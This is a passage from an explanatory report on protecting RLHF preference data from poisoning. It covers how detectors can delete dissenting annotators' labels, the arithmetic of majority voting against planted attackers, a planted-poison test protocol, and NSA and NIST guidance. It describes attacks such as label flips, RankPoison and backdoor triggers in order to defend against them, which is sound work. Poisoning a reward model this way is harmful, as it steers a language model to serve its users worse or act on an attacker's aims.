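If 5% of the data were poisoned, the same detector would be right about half the time. The last row uses the rates that Min and colleagues' influence scores achieved on length bias. At those rates, the developer would lose a third of the dataset and still keep 18 poisoned pairs.

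The effect of the 9 remaining pairs depends on what else is in the data. If an attacker flips all 20 labels on a harmful answer and the filter deletes 18 of those pairs, the two that remain are both false. The harmful answer still wins every comparison in which it appears, because deletion doesn't restore the honest labels that the attacker replaced. In a short training run, though, two labels affect a model less than 20 do.

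A better use of the detector is to send the flagged pairs to new annotators. In the first example, having three annotators relabel each of about 1,600 pairs would take about 4,700 judgements, or 16% of the work of labelling the dataset once. If the new labels are honest, the harmful answer would have 18 correct labels against two false ones, and the developer would keep the clean pairs. With the detector in the last row, relabelling would take slightly more work than labelling the whole dataset again.

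Automatically reversing every flagged label would take less work, but it would also reverse about 1,500 honest labels, nearly 17 times as many as the attacker flipped.

### Who loses when the filter is wrong

Losing the 1,500 clean pairs would hardly affect the reward model if they were a random sample. But many detectors flag labels that conflict with the rest of the data, so the clean pairs they wrongly flag come mostly from people who disagree with the majority.

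Some of that disagreement is valuable. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators among the reasons honest preference data is noisy. A pharmacist might reject a popular answer because it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. If the other annotators miss the problem, a filter may delete the only correct label.

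The effect on a minority can be large even when the overall loss is small. Suppose a group of annotators supplies 3,000 of the 30,000 labels and disagrees with the majority on a fifth of them. All 600 of those dissenting labels could be among the 1,500 wrongly deleted pairs, leaving only the 80% of the group's labels that match the majority's view. A reward model trained on the remaining data would score responses as if the group shared the majority's preferences, and a language model trained on those scores would serve users with the minority's preferences less well. Accuracy on the usual test could even rise if the developer filtered the test pairs in the same way.

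No study seems to have measured whose labels a developer removes when filtering preference data for poison. A developer who records who made each label can check by comparing how often the detector flags labels from each annotator or group. If it flags 5% of all labels but 20% of one group's, someone should read the flagged pairs before deleting them. The group could be honest people with a shared view or attackers with a shared goal, and the developer can't tell which from the flag rate alone.

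### Limiting how much each annotator controls

Wu and colleagues propose, but didn't test, two changes to data collection. One is using many annotators who each label a small part of the data, and the other is having several people label each pair and taking the majority vote.

Their example of a dataset with only 70 annotators appears to be BeaverTails, a collection of answers to provocative questions. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 70 crowdworkers labelled it. The larger release has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 different answers, so more than three people labelled each answer on average. Each of the 30,207 answers in the smaller release had only one annotator.

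An annotator's share of the dataset can understate their influence on a particular answer. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to rank several answers to the same prompt, so someone who ranks three answers decides all three resulting preference pairs. The smaller release has about as many preference pairs as answers, so each answer appears in only two pairs on average. One dishonest annotator could therefore decide every pair that includes an answer while labelling a tiny fraction of the dataset. A developer could prevent this by giving the pairs from each prompt to different people, although ranking several answers at once is quicker.

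Majority voting looks very effective if honest annotators always agree. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who are dishonest, and suppose that the developer assigns them at random. The attackers capture a pair when they have at least two of three votes, or three of five:

$$P_3 = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3, \qquad P_5 = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

With four attackers among 70 annotators, $p$ is 5.7%. They capture about 0.94% of the pairs with three votes and 0.17% with five. If the developer also stops anyone from voting twice on the same pair, the figures fall to 0.73% and 0.07%. In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, the attackers would control about 1,700 labels with one vote per pair. With the rule against voting twice, they would control about 220 with three votes or 21 with five, and they couldn't choose which ones.

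This protection disappears if annotators can choose their own tasks, because two attackers could then both label every pair they want to change. It also weakens quickly as the number of attackers grows. If a fifth of the annotators are attackers, they hold the majority on about 10% of the pairs with three votes per pair and 6% with five.

### Voting when honest annotators disagree

Honest annotators often disagreed on the BeaverTails dataset. Ji and colleagues report 60.91% agreement on which answer was less harmful and 62.39% on which was more helpful.

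A simple model of how this affects voting assumes that every pair is equally difficult and that an honest annotator chooses the more popular answer with probability $q$. Two honest annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.6091 when $q$ is about 0.73. The four attackers always vote for the less popular answer.

| Votes per pair | Less popular answer wins, no attackers | Less popular answer wins, four attackers | Pairs changed by the attackers |
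|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 18% | 23% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 17% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Collecting three or five votes per pair makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels that attackers change. With three votes per pair, each attacker votes on three times as many pairs, and the two honest votes split often enough for the attacker to decide many of those pairs. Even 25 votes per pair would not remove the attackers' influence completely.

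Voting works better on questions with clearer answers. Before ranking the responses, the BeaverTails annotators judged whether each one was safe, and they agreed 81.68% of the time. By the same calculation, the four attackers would change 5.1% of these judgements if each response got one vote, 3.4% with three votes and 1.9% with five.

A developer can use the safety verdicts to protect the rankings. Ji and colleagues required annotators to rank every harmless answer above every harmful one. Annotators who thought a verdict was wrong could flag the answer, and the research team then checked and corrected the comparisons. If the developer decides the verdicts by vote, a program can reject any ranking that breaks this rule. An attacker could then flip only pairs in which both answers have the same verdict. This would restrict an attacker who wants to promote dangerous answers, but it would do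 little against one who wants longer answers, because same-verdict pairs probably make up at least half of the data.

Real pairs also vary in difficulty. Almost everyone would prefer the salt answer to the hot iron for a wine stain, so a vote would protect that label well. On a pair that divides honest annotators evenly, one attacker among three voters decides the result half the time. RankPoison, the attack that made a chatbot long-winded, flips comparisons where a reward model gives the two answers similar scores. If those pairs also divide annotators, voting will help least against that attack.

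A majority vote also discards the minority's view on every pair that divides the vote. The developer could instead train on the vote shares, so that a pair with a 3–2 split gets a label of 0.6. This preserves the disagreement, but four attackers out of 70 could shift the average label by up to about 6 percentage points.

### Testing a defence with planted poison

Because the effect of a defence depends so much on the data and the model, a developer needs to test it on their own. The most direct way is to plant known poison in copies of the dataset and see what survives. A useful test would work as follows:

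1. Set aside trusted test pairs and decide what counts as a pass. For example, the developer might accept a loss of one percentage point in clean accuracy, and an attack success rate no more than five points above that of a clean model.
2. Have one team plant a different kind of poison in each copy of the data: consistent flips on one answer, flips of close comparisons that favour longer answers, a trigger with flipped labels, and injected pairs that praise a chosen name. Make versions with 30, 90 and 300 poisoned pairs, and leave some copies unchanged.
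3. Have a second team apply the defence without knowing which copies contain poison or how much. This avoids giving the defender the attack budget.
4. Train reward models on each copy from several random starting points, both with and without the defence. If the defence deletes data, also train models after deleting the same number of pairs at random.
5. Record how much of the planted poison the defence removed, how often the attack succeeded, and how accurate each model was on clean pairs. Report accuracy separately for groups of annotators who tend to disagree.
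6. Train language models on the resulting rewards and measure how often they do what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, test prompts both with and without the trigger.
7. Repeat the test with a team that knows the defence and tries to get past it.

The random deletions show whether an improvement comes from the detector or just from having less data. The unchanged copies show how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no added poison.

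The number of training runs limits what the developer can conclude, and one run in which the attack fails is very weak evidence that the defence works. If an attack fails in all five runs, it could still succeed in up to 45% of future runs, because an attack with a 45% success rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty failures in a row would lower that limit to 14%.

The full test is expensive because four kinds of poison, three amounts and five runs require 60 reward models for each treatment, or 180 for the defended, undefended and random-deletion versions together. A developer could screen defences on small models first, but would have to confirm the results at full size because vulnerability doesn't change predictably as models grow. If the budget covers only one attack, consistent flips on a single answer would be a sensible choice, since this attack defeated three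 defences with so few false labels.

Privacy researchers already use a similar method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes audits in which researchers insert artificial examples, called canaries, into the training data and then measure whether traces of them appear in the model's output. It recommends these audits because theoretical guarantees alone often give a poor estimate of a model's actual privacy. Workshop slides from NIST (2026) also list a series of challenges that use data poisoning to test detectors of backdoors, also called Trojans. Planting false preference labels would apply the same idea to feedback data.

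The test measures how well the defence handles the poison that the developer added. A pass would not prove that the original dataset is clean, because poison already in it could be of a different kind. The developer should also give every planted pair a permanent identifier, so that nobody later trains a public model on a poisoned copy by mistake.

### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the most specific official advice on protecting feedback data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with two other US agencies and the national cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends digital signatures for datasets used in RLHF and other post-training. The original data should be signed, and anyone who later changes it should sign the new version. The agencies also recommend keeping a permanent record of every change and holding user feedback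 to the same security standards as other training data.

Signatures help when someone edits the finished file, an attack that voting can't stop. If an attacker republishes a public dataset with altered labels, a developer who checks the original publisher's signature will notice the change. But signatures don't help against a dishonest annotator, whose false labels will be correctly signed.

The record of changes is useful in that case too, at least after an attack has succeeded. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. If the developer knows who supplied those examples, they can review everything else that person labelled.

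The advice on detection has less evidence behind it. NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training to find and remove suspicious data, but gives no success rates. In the preference experiments, several such detectors missed most of the poisoned data. The guidance also suggests that sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from an attack, while gradual changes are more likely to come from ordinary changes in its input data. A successful promotion attack may cause neither, because it can leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

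Another recommendation is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poison. For preference data, the clean data would have to include new labels on the attacker's target.

The agencies are more cautious about filtering the huge datasets used to build general-purpose models, calling this "a best-effort endeavor". They say developers should ideally provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. A planted-poison test would provide that evidence for preference data.

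NIST is more doubtful about detection. It describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and says that cleaning the training data works less well against stealthy backdoor attacks than against those in which the attacker controls a large share of the data. For targeted attacks, it mainly recommends access controls, checks on the data, and records of where the data came from. It also mentions differential privacy, the basis of ALIBI, but warns that it can lower accuracy.

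NIST names RLHF as a possible target partly because developers may deliberately collect feedback from many people. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' advice to use more annotators. More annotators reduce each person's share of the labels, but they are harder to vet, and one attacker can open several accounts. Adding annotators therefore helps only if the developer can be fairly sure the accounts belong to different people.

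According to NIST, poisoning is difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists are attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems continued to learn from new data after release, so outsiders could influence them by using them. A developer who regularly retrains a reward model on users' upvotes and downvotes is similarly exposed, probably more so than one who buys a single fixed set of labels from known annotators.

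NIST is still developing more detailed US guidance. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers cybersecurity risks from AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that the draft received more than 1,400 comments. In a separate project, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, NIST is adapting its standard security controls to AI, including controls for training data. It was still developing these controls in August 2026.

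In the meantime, a developer can limit the damage from poison that gets through. NIST suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, and designing the system so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do less harm. For a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores, the developer could require a person to approve any consequential action the chatbot proposes, however highly the reward model scored it.
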